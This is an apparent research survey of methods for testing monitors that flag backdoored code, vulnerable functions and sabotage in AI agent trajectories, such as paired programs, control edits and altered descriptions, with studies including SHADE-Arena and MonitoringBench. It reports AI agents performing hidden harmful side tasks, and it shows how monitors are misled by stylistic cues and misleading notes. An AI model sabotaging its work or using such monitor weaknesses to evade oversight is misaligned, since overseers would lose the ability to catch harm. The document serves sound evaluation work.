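Asking a language model whether the code is safe takes less work than running the attack and the unit tests, but the answer is less reliable. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for automatic security repairs, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judged whether proposed repairs worked, and their verdicts matched the test results only 76% to 81% of the time. They overlooked some errors that stopped the code from compiling or running, and they rejected some working repairs that looked different from the official one. Newer models may do better, but one model's labels are also a poor standard for testing another, since both may overlook the same faults.

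Most available pairs still haven't been verified this way. Of the 5,705 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled, 1,541 had passed a check that involved running the code, and nearly all of those came from ARVO. The labels for the other 4,164 came from commits.

### Whether a reviewer can judge the harm

A label can be correct even though nobody could work it out from the text shown, as with the patched function that called `erealloc`. One function in DiverseVul divides the size of an array by `num_splits`, which it receives from its caller. If the caller passes zero, the program crashes. The vulnerability was real, but someone reading only this function can't know whether every caller already rules out zero.

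Risse and colleagues found 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample, and none could be identified as vulnerable without further context. In 40% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset, the missing context was the values that callers pass in, as with `num_splits`. In another 43% to 52%, it was the behavior of functions that the vulnerable one calls. Most of the remaining cases depended on settings or definitions elsewhere in the program.

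They then took 90 functions labeled as safe and tried to invent a plausible program in which each would be dangerous, succeeding for 82. A monitor would therefore flag nearly all of these functions if it flagged any code that could fail in some program, and clear nearly all of them if it required proof of danger. This may partly explain why models tend to give both versions of a PrimeVul pair the same verdict.

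Juliet has the same weakness, although its labels are correct by design. Croft and colleagues found that a quarter of its entries had an exact copy with the opposite label. The copies came from helper functions that perform an unsafe operation, such as writing to a buffer without checking its size. These functions do damage only when another part of the program passes them certain values, so the same code appears in both vulnerable and safe examples.

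Cichoń and Dmitruk trained classifiers that beat chance on pairs of similar length, but a classifier can recognize an added repair without knowing whether the program needed it. They accept that some pairs can't be decided from the function alone, and note that nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. For a representative score, they recommend selecting pairs that a reader can decide from the text.

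Planted backdoors in short, complete programs are easier to judge fairly. Debsarkar and Nahata's monitors read the problem statement along with the whole program, so they had enough information to work out the correct output for any input. Without the statement, a special case for N = 1000 could be either sabotage or a requirement of the task.

For larger software, evaluators can ask people who know where the planted edit is whether the material given to the monitor is enough to establish the harm. Experts seem able to answer this consistently, since the two researchers in the study by Risse and colleagues agreed 98% of the time on whether a vulnerability depended on outside context. If the material is not enough, evaluators can add the missing callers or definitions to both versions, or drop the pair.

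## Finding cues that give the planted version away

A monitor can score well by relying on shortcuts even when every label is right. The *Tutorial* from the makers of DSPy, a software library for tuning language-model prompts, includes a pair from the APPS backdoor dataset with two obvious shortcuts.

The task is to count the wake-up times that let two friends chat online. The honest program, which a person wrote, begins with `__author__ = 'sonerik'`. The backdoored program, which a language model wrote, counts wrongly when only one wake-up time is possible, and one of its comments mentions a "hidden bug" in exactly that case. A monitor could get this pair right by looking for a signature or the word "bug", without working out what either program prints.

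Researchers often remove the comments for this reason. Debsarkar and Nahata found the `#` sign, which starts a comment in Python, in 68.5% of the backdoored programs and 17.6% of the honest ones. After they removed the comments, it remained in fewer than 1% of each. But removing comments doesn't remove a signature like this one, which is a line of code, or each author's habits of naming, spacing and layout.

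### Classifiers that cannot find the harm

An evaluator can measure how well such cues identify the planted version by building a classifier that cannot detect the harm itself. Debsarkar and Nahata built two, both logistic regressions, which learn a weight for each feature and add up the weighted features to get a score.

The bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word and each pair of neighboring words occurs in a program, and gives less weight to words that occur in most programs. It never runs the code and ignores word order beyond immediate neighbors, so it can't follow a calculation or predict an output. The no-code classifier uses only the problem's difficulty, the number of test cases and the length of the problem statement.

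The bag-of-words classifier, trained on an honest and a backdoored program for each of 1,209 problems, had an AUROC of 0.806 on the standard test set. That set has one program for each of 1,375 other problems.

A classifier with many features can get an AUROC above 0.5 by luck. To test for this, the whole procedure was repeated 1,000 times with the "honest" and "backdoored" labels randomly shuffled. The AUROC was 0.541 or less in 95% of these runs, so luck does not explain the 0.806 obtained with the real labels.

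The monitors used for comparison come from *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), which tested 24 open-weight models on the same test set with the comments removed. The models belong to nine families and have between 0.36 billion and 32 billion parameters. Jha asked each model whether a program contained a backdoor and based the suspicion score on how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no". The median monitor had an AUROC of 0.610, and the bag-of-words classifier scored higher than 20 of the 24.

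| Baseline | What it reads | AUROC | Monitors below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | Code without comments | 0.806 | 20 of 24 |
| Bag-of-words | Code with comments | 0.891 | 22 of 24 |
| No-code classifier | Difficulty, number of tests, statement length | 0.766 | 20 of 24 |
| Number of comments | Code with comments | 0.696 | not compared |
| Code length | Code without comments | 0.473 | not compared |

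The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 2,418 labeled programs in the same collection, while the monitors had only a prompt. Many of the monitors are also weak. Six did no better than chance on Jha's own measure, and OLMo-2-32B, the largest in the pool, was among the poorer ones. The four that beat the classifier all have at least 24 billion parameters. After Debsarkar and Nahata excluded the 24 backdoored programs that failed their checks, these four had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.96, and the classifier rose to 0.817, still above the other 20 monitors.

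Language models can therefore do better on this test set than a word count. But an AUROC of 0.75 is no evidence of whether a monitor is finding backdoors.

The classifier's weights give some idea of which cues it used. The strongest features for backdoored code were `and`, `==` and `if`, which appear in almost any added special case. They are somewhat related to the harm, since a backdoor usually needs a condition that checks for its trigger. The strongest features for honest code were habits of human competition programmers, such as `for i`, which are unrelated to the harm. The AUROC does not show how much each group of features contributed.

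### How choosing successful backdoors leaks the label

The no-code classifier reached 0.766 because the test set combines problems where a backdoor worked with problems where one failed, so the label partly reflects whether the attack succeeded. A model had written a backdoored program for 892 of the 1,375 problems. In 172 cases the backdoor worked, and the backdoored program went into the test set. In the other 720 it failed, and the human solution to that problem went in as an honest example.

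A flaw is more likely to get past 20 tests than past 40, so problems with few tests are easier to attack. In the test set, problems with a backdoored program had 21 tests on average and those with an honest program had 39. Anyone who guessed "backdoored" whenever a problem had few tests would do well.

Debsarkar and Nahata trained this classifier on some of the test set's problems and scored it on the rest. They could not train it on the official training set because each problem there comes with both an honest and a backdoored program, so the facts about the problem are the same for both labels. On a separate slice of 413 test problems, the classifier scored 0.716, which still beat 17 monitors.

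They also trained the classifier on problems from outside the official sets, and the AUROC fell to 0.298. A value that far below 0.5 means the classifier had learned the relationship backwards. The honest programs in the new training data came from problems that the test set's makers had filtered out, many because they had only two or three tests. Having few tests therefore indicated an honest program in the training data, the reverse of the pattern in the test set. When Debsarkar and Nahata left out problems with fewer than four tests, the AUROC rose to 0.629.

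A cue like this depends on how someone selected the items, and it may disappear or reverse in the next collection, so a metadata baseline should be fitted within the set used to score the monitors. If the baseline scores low on other data, this set may still contain the cue.

Monitors don't normally see how many tests a problem has, but they can often judge its difficulty from the statement. Across the full dataset, difficulty alone gives an AUROC of 0.682. To fix this, Debsarkar and Nahata suggest choosing the honest examples without regard to whether an attack on the problem succeeded.

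### What pairing removes and what it leaves

Pairing removes the metadata cue, because both programs in a pair solve the same problem. A classifier whose only input is facts about the problem must give both programs the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.500.

Even without comments, the code contains cues that let the bag-of-words classifier give the backdoored program the higher score in 89.7% of matched pairs. DSPy reports that GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, did worse on the same kind of pair, ranking 69 of 100 correctly with its original prompt and 81 after automatic tuning.

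These figures are not fully comparable. The tutorial counts a tie as a failure, and a monitor that gives whole numbers from 0 to 100 is likely to tie often, for instance by giving both programs 0. But the 81 is probably a little too high, because it is the best result among several prompts on the same 100 pairs. The tutorial also left the comments in, which should have helped the monitor. With comments, the bag-of-words classifier ranked 96.2% of pairs correctly.

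Debsarkar and Nahata then split the pairs by whether the backdoor worked. The classifier ranked 93.5% of the pairs correctly when the backdoor worked and 87.9% when it never triggered. Since a backdoor that never triggers does no harm, the second figure can't come from detecting harm. It could come from the program author's style or from traces of the failed attempt, such as a special case that never applies. These pairs can't separate the two explanations, because people wrote all the honest programs and language models wrote all the backdoored ones.

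Testing against more attackers does not solve this. In one of their tests, the classifier was trained on several models' backdoors and ranked 96.9% of pairs correctly when the backdoors came from a different source. Jha found similar consistency among the 24 monitors. The monitors' ranking against one attacking model had a correlation of 0.95 with their average ranking against six, and Jha concluded that they were not responding to one attacker's style. That seems right, but a monitor that recognized model-written code in general would produce the same result, because every attacker was a language model.

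Some attacker models write more recognizable code than others. Against the same human solutions, the bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 0.931 on backdoored programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.748 on those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although only 24 problems had a GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor. A monitor may therefore catch one model's backdoors more often than another's because the first model's code is easier to recognize, even if both models hide flaws equally well.

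### Swapping one author at a time

Separating style from traces of an attempt requires pairs written by a single author, so Debsarkar and Nahata used the separately written pairs in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both programs. They then mixed these with the original pairs, replacing only the honest programs or only the backdoored ones. Each of the four combinations covers the same 623 problems, and they trained a new bag-of-words classifier for each.

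The researchers decided how to interpret the result before computing it. The important test was separating human code from Sonnet 5's backdoored programs. If the classifier did this about as well as it separated the original pairs, that would mean it depended on a difference between authors. If it did only about as well as on the pairs written by Sonnet 5 alone, that would mean Sonnet 5's backdoored programs were simply harder to recognize.

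| Honest programs by | Backdoored programs by older models | Backdoored programs by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.865 | 0.981 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.956 | 0.750 |

The AUROC fell only when the same author wrote both programs. The classifier separated human code from Sonnet 5's backdoors even more easily than it separated the original pairs, with an AUROC of 0.981. Nearly all of Sonnet 5's backdoors in this set fail, so both groups were mostly harmless programs, and the classifier could have told them apart by Sonnet 5's style.

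Both programs in the pairs behind the 0.956 result came from language models, so the shortcut does not require a contrast between people and machines. Any two authors may differ enough to create it. Having a model rewrite the honest programs to remove human style may even make the shortcut stronger. When Debsarkar and Nahata replaced only the honest side, using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.961 on 668 problems. One model's code is probably more uniform than that of many different programmers, which would make it easier to recognize.

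The pattern was the same with a second, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two mixed combinations had AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.966, compared with 0.856 for the original pairs of the same problems. When Haiku 4.5 wrote both sides of each pair, the AUROC dropped to 0.534, barely above chance.

### How much of the advantage remains

The retained-advantage ratio expresses how much of a classifier's success survives when one author writes both programs. It divides the classifier's advantage over chance on the one-author pairs by its advantage on the original pairs of the same problems:

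ratio = (one-author AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

For Sonnet 5, this ratio is (0.750 − 0.5) / (0.865 − 0.5) = 0.250 / 0.365, or about 0.685. Debsarkar and Nahata report 0.687, presumably because they used unrounded values. A ratio of 0 means the classifier drops to chance once the authors are the same, and a ratio of 1 means it performs just as well.

Using the same problems for both AUROCs is important because the classifier gets worse with less data. Its AUROC averaged 0.851 on random samples of 623 original pairs and 0.773 on samples of 99. Without the ratio, an evaluator could mistake a small dataset for one free of giveaway cues.

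| One-author pairs | Problems | AUROC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, different prompts for the two programs | 623 | 0.750 | 0.687 |
| Sonnet 5, matching prompts | 586 | 0.641 | 0.390 |
| Sonnet 5, backdoor added to its own honest program | 427 | 0.625 | 0.366 |
| Haiku 4.5, different prompts | 611 | 0.534 | 0.097 |
| Sonnet 5, different prompts, working backdoors only | 99 | 0.749 | 0.861 |

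More than two-thirds of the advantage remained in the first row, which is surprising if the classifier relied on authorship. Much of it came from the prompts. Sonnet 5 defined a function called `main`, which is harmless, in 67% of its backdoored programs but only 38.5% of its honest ones. Debsarkar and Nahata then asked for the honest program using the backdoor prompt without the request for a flaw. This reduced the ratio to 0.390, and also hiding variable and function names reduced it to 0.337. Haiku 4.5 never defined `main` in this way, which may be why so little of the classifier's advantage remained on its pairs. An evaluator who wants comparable programs therefore needs to match the wording of the prompts as well as the author.

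The high ratio for working backdoors more likely comes from the problems themselves than from the classifier recognizing real sabotage. The working backdoors cover only the 99 problems on which Sonnet 5 managed to produce one. When Debsarkar and Nahata replaced them with failed attempts on the same problems, the AUROC fell only from 0.751 to 0.745. The question remains open, because with so few problems the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.662 to 1.089.

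The near-copies, which Sonnet 5 made by editing its own honest programs, are the closest of these sets to minimal pairs, and the classifier still beat chance on them. Most of the text that differs in a near-copy is the backdoor itself. A word-counting classifier can detect an extra `if` and `==` whatever the condition does, so it may have some advantage even on a perfect minimal pair. A monitor that flagged every added condition would have the same advantage. To find out whether a monitor does more than that, an evaluator has to test it on a harmless edit of the same kind.

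### The length of patched code

In pairs made from security fixes, length is a simpler cue. The patched function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, so guessing that the longer function is the patched one does better than their best classifier trained on model activations, which ranked 83.4% of pairs correctly.

They also trained a classifier on word frequencies. It ranked 72.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 42% to 50% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. To see how much this result depended on length, they grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two functions.

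| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000 | 72.8% |
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 64% |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 85% |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 85% |
| Vulnerable function is the longer one | 125 | 45% |

The word-frequency classifier did best on pairs whose lengths differed clearly, and fell slightly below chance when the vulnerable function was longer. Much of its success therefore came from the code that repairs add. It still scored 64% on pairs of nearly equal length, so the words carry some other information, which could be about the vulnerability or about how programmers usually write repairs.

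Grouping the pairs by a possible cue, such as which version is longer, helps when an evaluator can't rebuild them, as with real security fixes. If a monitor does well overall but fails on the pairs whose vulnerable function is longer, it has probably learned to look for added code.

Length has to be tested as a cue separately for each dataset and each way of preparing it. In the APPS test set without comments, code length alone had an AUROC of 0.473, no better than chance. On matched pairs with the comments left in, length alone ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly, presumably because the models wrote more comments than the people did. Length can also predict the label in records of agents' actions, even when the same models produced both kinds of record.

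### Whether monitors use the cues

Debsarkar and Nahata caution that a strong baseline shows only that someone could predict the labels without finding a backdoor, not that any monitor does so.

Risse and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about vulnerability detectors. They trained a classifier on word counts alone and compared its F1 with the best published results. F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1. The classifier scored 0.86 on BigVul, where the best detector scored 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best scored 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector.

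Since such functions can't be judged without their context, shortcuts could plausibly explain the high published scores. But Risse and colleagues did not examine what those detectors had learned. The low result on DiverseVul is also inconclusive, because there might be a simple feature that this one classifier couldn't find.

There is some evidence that monitors working only from a prompt leave obvious cues unused. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked six open models whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probability of "yes" for the two functions in a pair. The vulnerable function got the higher probability in only 45% to 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would have been right in 87.5% of pairs.

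Jha found a correlation of at most 0.13 between code length and suspicion score in the two strongest of the 24 monitors. On pairs written only by Sonnet 5, Debsarkar and Nahata found almost no relation between which pairs the bag-of-words classifier got right and which a Sonnet 5 monitor got right. The monitor's results also changed much less than the classifier's when they changed the author of the honest programs. But they tested only two monitors this way and had trained neither on the dataset.

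A monitor can learn these cues during training or tuning. In the DSPy tutorial, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrites the monitor's prompt and favors versions that rank more pairs correctly. The final prompt includes an instruction to suspect intent when there are "explicit hints in comments". That instruction makes sense for a dataset in which models described their own bugs, but it doesn't help detect a backdoor that has no such comment. The tutorial does not measure how much this instruction contributed to the improvement from 69 to 81 correct pairs. Running the tuned monitor on the same pairs without comments would show how much it depends on them, and an author swap would show how much it depends on style.

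## Adding harmless edits and changed descriptions as controls

A backdoor is usually odd as well as harmful, since few programs treat one customer number differently from all the others. A monitor that scores the backdoored version above the clean one may be reacting only to the oddness. To find out, the evaluator needs a third version with an equally odd edit that does no harm.

### What a control edit has to match

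The harmless change is a control edit. The version of the 2003 kernel file with "==" is an almost ideal example, because its two added lines do nothing.

Evaluators usually have to write the control edit themselves. It should be about as long as the harmful edit, in the same place, and use the same kind of code. If the backdoor adds a condition that checks for a trigger, the control edit should add a condition too. Renaming a variable would be easier, but then a monitor that flags every new condition would flag only the backdoor and appear to have detected the harm.

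As with the pair itself, the same author should write the harmful and harmless edits from matching prompts, and the control version must pass the same checks as the clean version.

### Four versions of one program

A fourth version keeps the clean code but changes the accompanying text, such as the author's name, the wording of the review task or the result of an earlier scan. The new text must not change what the program is supposed to do, because code that is correct under one specification can be wrong under another.

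A monitor that responds to harm should give a high score to the harmful edit and low scores to the other three versions. If a monitor responds to oddness, it will score the control edit about as high as the harmful one. A monitor that relies on the description will score the fourth version differently from the first, although their code is the same.

In an invented example, a billing routine adds up a customer's invoices in whole cents. The harmful edit adds three lines that leave out the last invoice for one customer number. The control edit adds three lines that add up the invoices for that customer number in reverse order, which gives the same total. The fourth version adds a note that a newly hired developer wrote the original code. Three monitors score the four versions from 0 to 100.

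| Version | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 12 | 38 |
| Harmful edit | 81 | 81 | 62 |
| Control edit | 20 | 77 | 42 |
| Clean code, changed description | 14 | 15 | 66 |

With the threshold at 50, all three monitors flag the harmful edit and clear the clean version, so an ordinary paired test would count all three as correct. Monitors A and B have identical scores on that pair, with a rise of 69 points. The control edit alone raises A's score by 8 points and B's by 65, which leaves 61 points for the harm in A's case and only 4 in B's. B's score therefore responds mostly to the presence of a strange special case and hardly at all to what that case does.

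Monitor C responds to the harm, since it scores the harmful edit 20 points above the control edit. But the note about the author raises the score by 28 points, more than the harmful edit does, and pushes harmless code over the threshold.

These subtractions are rough because a score already near 100 cannot rise much. A single program is also weak evidence, since its control edit may happen to look more or less suspicious than the harmful one, so the evaluator should compare the four versions over many programs.

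### Using failed sabotage as a control

Control edits can also come from sabotage attempts that had no effect. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had a language model insert bugs into working machine-learning projects and then tested whether other models could fix them. The inserting model often made many changes at once, and some, which the paper calls decoys, turned out to be harmless.

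To separate the decoys from the real bugs, they applied each change alone to the clean project, ran the project and compared its performance with the original's. A change counted as a bug if it crashed the run or lowered performance by more than the normal variation between runs. Where they had measured that variation, they set the limit at three standard deviations. A change that left performance within the normal range counted as a decoy.

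Wu and colleagues used this information to grade repairs, so that a model could get full credit without undoing a decoy. They did not test monitors, but their procedure already produces three of the four versions: the clean project, the project with one damaging change and the project with one harmless change. The same model wrote both changes while trying to do damage, so they should look alike in style and in any signs of attempted sabotage.

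That likeness also makes decoys difficult to use as controls, because a monitor that looks for bad intent could reasonably flag a failed attempt, such as the backdoors whose trigger the task rules out. An evaluator who wants controls that deserve a low score should keep only decoys that a reviewer would accept as ordinary code. The decoy should also come from the same part of the project as the harmful change, since a change to a log message is a poor match for a change to the training procedure.

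Whether a change counts as a decoy depends on the measurement. One inserted bug shifted a set of labels by one position. The project's own validation score stayed at 0.953, but its score on the held-out test data fell to 0.017, so anyone who checked only the validation score would have taken the bug for a decoy. Wu and colleagues used the test score, so their decoys may still change the validation score. Neither score would reveal a change that copies private data to another machine.

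Decoys may also be scarce. In the hardest set of tasks, 1,042 of the 1,068 inserted changes did measurable damage on their own, which leaves at most 26 decoys. An evaluator who needs more could ask the model for harmless changes, but would have to use different prompts for harmful and harmless edits.

### The same code with a different description

The fourth version tests a common situation, since reviewers usually receive code with a name, a task and the results of other tools. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied three parts of its description: who had written it, how the prompt framed the review task, and what an earlier check had concluded. Each part had a reassuring and an alarming form, in two wordings.

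They tested eight models on the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set, and on 970 Python and 1,242 Java functions that were all vulnerable. They measured each effect as the difference between the catch rates under the alarming and reassuring descriptions, divided by the catch rate under a neutral prompt. The average effect was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Of the 144 differences in catch rate, 133 were statistically significant.

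The table shows how catch rates and false-positive rates on the PrimeVul pairs changed for five of the models when the description went from reassuring to alarming, using the first wording of each. Each cell gives the change in catch rate, then the change in false-positive rate, both in percentage points.

| Model | Author | Task framing | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |
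| Mistral Small 3 | +24 / +25 | +30 / +27 | −9 / −14 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |

Task framing moved every model in the expected direction, but the other two cues sometimes moved models in the opposite direction. GPT 5.2, for example, flagged fewer functions when the description said an earlier analysis had found them vulnerable. A cue that makes one monitor stricter therefore won't necessarily do the same to another.

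An average near zero can also hide changes in individual verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the author's description changed the verdict on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in the expected direction and 15 in the opposite one. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. The changes could also be due to chance, since a model may change a few verdicts when it reads the same prompt twice. Repeating the prompt with the description unchanged would measure how often this happens.

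The author's description changed the catch rate by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require a reader to follow the program's state, such as a division by zero, and 8.6 points for flaws with a recognizable pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the harder cases lie closer to the threshold, where a small influence is enough to change the verdict.

### Do descriptions change more than the willingness to flag?

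The two numbers in each cell of the table are nearly equal. Across all models, cues and wordings, each additional point in the catch rate came with a 0.994-point increase in the false-positive rate. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the descriptions made models more or less willing to flag code without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

The models' written reasons support this. GPT 5.2 cleared nine vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt but flagged them when the description named an expert author. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine, and its reason was clearly wrong in five.

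A model might still be using the description sensibly. If new hires really make more mistakes, a reviewer has grounds to look harder at their code, and may also require less evidence before flagging something. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a closer look would not produce more false alarms, but requiring less evidence would raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. However, half of the PrimeVul functions in their test were vulnerable whatever the description said, so the author's name gave no information about the code.

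The data also can't show whether a description would make a good monitor worse at detecting harm, because the models tested could barely tell the two versions apart under any description. Between 49% and 55% of their flags were correct, compared with 50% for random flagging. Anything that makes such a model flag more often will raise its flag rates on both versions by about the same amount.

Testing this properly requires a fifth version that combines the harmful edit with the changed description. Monitor C scored the clean routine 38 and the harmful one 62, a gap of 24. The new description raised the clean routine's score to 66. If it raises the harmful routine's score to 90, the gap is still 24 and C has only become more likely to flag code. If the harmful routine scores 70, the gap shrinks to 4 and C has lost most of its ability to tell the two apart.

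*Trusting the Tool* provides evidence against a simple change in models' willingness to flag code as vulnerable. It gave models notes from a code-analysis tool about particular operations, such as reading from an array, and compared true notes with false ones about the same operations. The false notes claimed either that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked (a false assurance) or that a repaired function lacked a check it contained (a false alarm). The whole study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

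The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The share of repaired functions it correctly cleared rose from 67% to 79% when the notes were false alarms, so false alarms did not simply make it more willing to flag code.

Seven other models, which the researchers chose before running any of them, showed the same asymmetry on average. False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. Kimi K2.6 was the exception and flagged most functions regardless of the notes. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

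The models' answers suggest that this happens because a model told that a check is missing looks for it and often finds it, while a model told that the check exists has less reason to look. Deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually spot both when it checked. Qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

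These results don't fully answer the question about discrimination either. The false assurances appeared only with vulnerable functions and the false alarms only with repaired ones, so the study can't show how the same description changes the gap between the two versions of a pair. Confirming that a check is absent is also harder than finding one that is present.

Both findings can be true because they involve different kinds of description. An author's name makes no claim about the code, so the model has nothing to verify, but a note about a particular line can guide how the model reads the code. Evaluators should test general and specific descriptions separately. They should also report results for reassuring and alarming descriptions separately, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average.

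Anyone who chooses a prompt because it resists misleading notes also needs to test it on new programs. In *Trusting the Tool*, an instruction that presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to select the instruction. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Having the model verify the notes in a separate step worked better, raising accuracy from 54% to 66% on new functions, although the gain for Qwen-plus was half as large and not significant.

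### Reviewers that reject correct code

The comparison of the four versions works only if the monitor clears most clean code. If it already flags the clean version, neither a control edit nor an alarming description can add a flag, and the monitor may appear unaffected by both. Jin and Chen found that some model reviewers rejected correct programs almost often enough to cause this problem. Their rejection rate on correct programs corresponds to a monitor's false-positive rate.

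The rate of rejecting correct programs depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it answered only yes or no, but 73.2% when it also had to explain any rejection and supply a corrected program. On the correct MBPP programs, the rate rose from 35.9% (184 programs) to 87.9% (451 programs). The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to nearly zero, so a test on buggy programs alone would have shown an improvement.

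The other models were less consistent. On HumanEval, the longer prompt raised the rejection rate from 25.6% to 34.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 57.3% to 84.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation without a correction lowered its rate from 35.9% to 31.1%. The five models Jin and Chen tested are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current monitors.

Most of the mistaken rejections were about correctness rather than style. Among 4,190 of them, 48% claimed a logic error that did not exist, 14% added a requirement that the task did not contain, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary value and 12% misread the task. A control edit gives a reviewer that makes these errors more code to misjudge, so a high score on the control version may come from this tendency as well as from the edit's oddness. Comparing it with the score on the clean version helps to separate the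 two causes.

Asking a monitor to explain its verdict can therefore change that verdict. Evaluators who want to know why a monitor flagged something can record its score first and ask for the explanation in a separate request. If the monitor will give explanations in normal use, evaluators should also ask for them in the test, with the same prompt for all four versions.

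## Building pairs from agent trajectories

A monitor for AI agents reads a trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Changing one action in a trajectory is harder than changing one line of a program, because everything after the action has to be consistent with the change.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and at step 6 of 20 the agent also copies a customer list into a public folder. To make a harmless version, an evaluator deletes step 6. But the agent's listing of the public folder at step 9 still includes the customer list, and a backup program's report at step 14 still gives 212 files, which is now one too many. A monitor could recognize the harmless version by these contradictions without judging whether the copying was harmful.

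### Editing one run or running the agent twice

The evaluator can repair the record by restoring the computer to its state before step 6 and running the remaining commands again. The new outputs then agree with the edit, and the two versions differ only in the harmful action and its effects, which is as close as a trajectory comes to a minimal pair. The evaluator should rerun the commands for both versions, since clock times and process numbers could otherwise show which version was edited.

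The agent's later messages and actions still come from the original run and may not fit the new outputs. For example, if the output at step 9 now contains a warning, a real agent might react to it. The evaluator can drop such a pair or let the agent continue from step 9, but if the agent continues, the two versions no longer match from that point on.

It is easier to run the same agent twice on the same task, once with a harmful instruction and once without. Each record is internally consistent, and the agent itself produced every action. But an agent's output is partly random, so even two runs without the harmful instruction soon diverge. One may start with the log files and the other with the settings. Such runs share a task and an agent but hardly any text, so they are not a minimal pair.

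Most published tests use this easier method. SHADE-Arena (Kutasov et al., 2025) is an early example. Its agents get an ordinary main task, and in the attack runs they also get a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. The best monitor in the original tests had an AUROC of 0.87. Honest and attack runs share main tasks but are otherwise unmatched, so the 0.87 could reflect any difference between them.

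SHADE-Arena also shows that editing the record can cause trouble. Its software reminded the attacking agent of the side task at every turn but left the reminders out of the record, so the agent responds to text that isn't there. Including the reminders would state the side task outright. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) turned them off, and recent models carry out the side task often enough without them.

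The strongest text-reading monitor tested reached an AUROC of 0.977 on 14 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios. This is not directly comparable with the 0.87 from 2025, because the 0.977 was measured on individual steps instead of whole runs and with newer agents.

### What a second task changes

Agents tend to do worse on their main task when they also have a harmful side task. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) pairs each of 318 graphical desktop tasks with one of 81 harmful side tasks. Among pairs in which the side task does not itself spoil the main one, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 72% of the main tasks in honest runs and 61% in attack runs. In the SHADE-Arena runs of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the open model Kimi K3 fell from 56% to 34% on the ten scenarios with published grades. Attack runs therefore contain more unfinished or botched work, which a monitor may treat as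 suspicious.

The agent may also reveal its second aim in its messages, just as comments in some of the backdoored APPS programs revealed the backdoor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 83 of 318 runs with a standard attack prompt, but in only six with another prompt. The monitor's catch rate at a 3% false-positive rate barely changed, from 98% to 97%, so these slips were not the main reason it was high.

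Attack runs also contain an action the user didn't ask for, which honest runs usually don't. In one side task, the agent creates an email filter that deletes security alerts. The monitor gave this a suspicion score of 42 to 45 when the main task was about email filters, and 72 to 75 when it was about starring emails. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov conclude that the monitor reacts more to a departure from the task than to harm. One example can't establish that, but an evaluator could test it with a control run where the agent takes a harmless detour, such as creating a filter that sorts newsletters.

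### MonitoringBenchHonest

MonitoringBench is a collection of 2,644 successful attack runs by a coding agent. MonitoringBenchHonest, released in 2026, pairs 550 of them with 550 honest runs. Claude Opus 4.5 produced both sets on the same 116 tasks from BashArena, a benchmark of system-administration and programming work. Each task occurs equally often in the two sets, so the task alone doesn't help a monitor distinguish attacks from honest runs. In both sets, the agent could make only one tool call at a time.

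The prompts still differed. Opus 4.5 had detailed human-written guidance for the attacks, because it performed poorly without it, but had none for the honest runs. When building MonitoringBenchHonest, the researchers looked for other differences between the sets and removed two.

| Cue | Honest runs | Attack runs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a shell command | always "command" | always "cmd" | Changed to "cmd" everywhere |
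| Final submit step | in every run | in 78% of runs | Cut from every run |
| Tool calls per run | 24.4 | 27.0 | Left in place |
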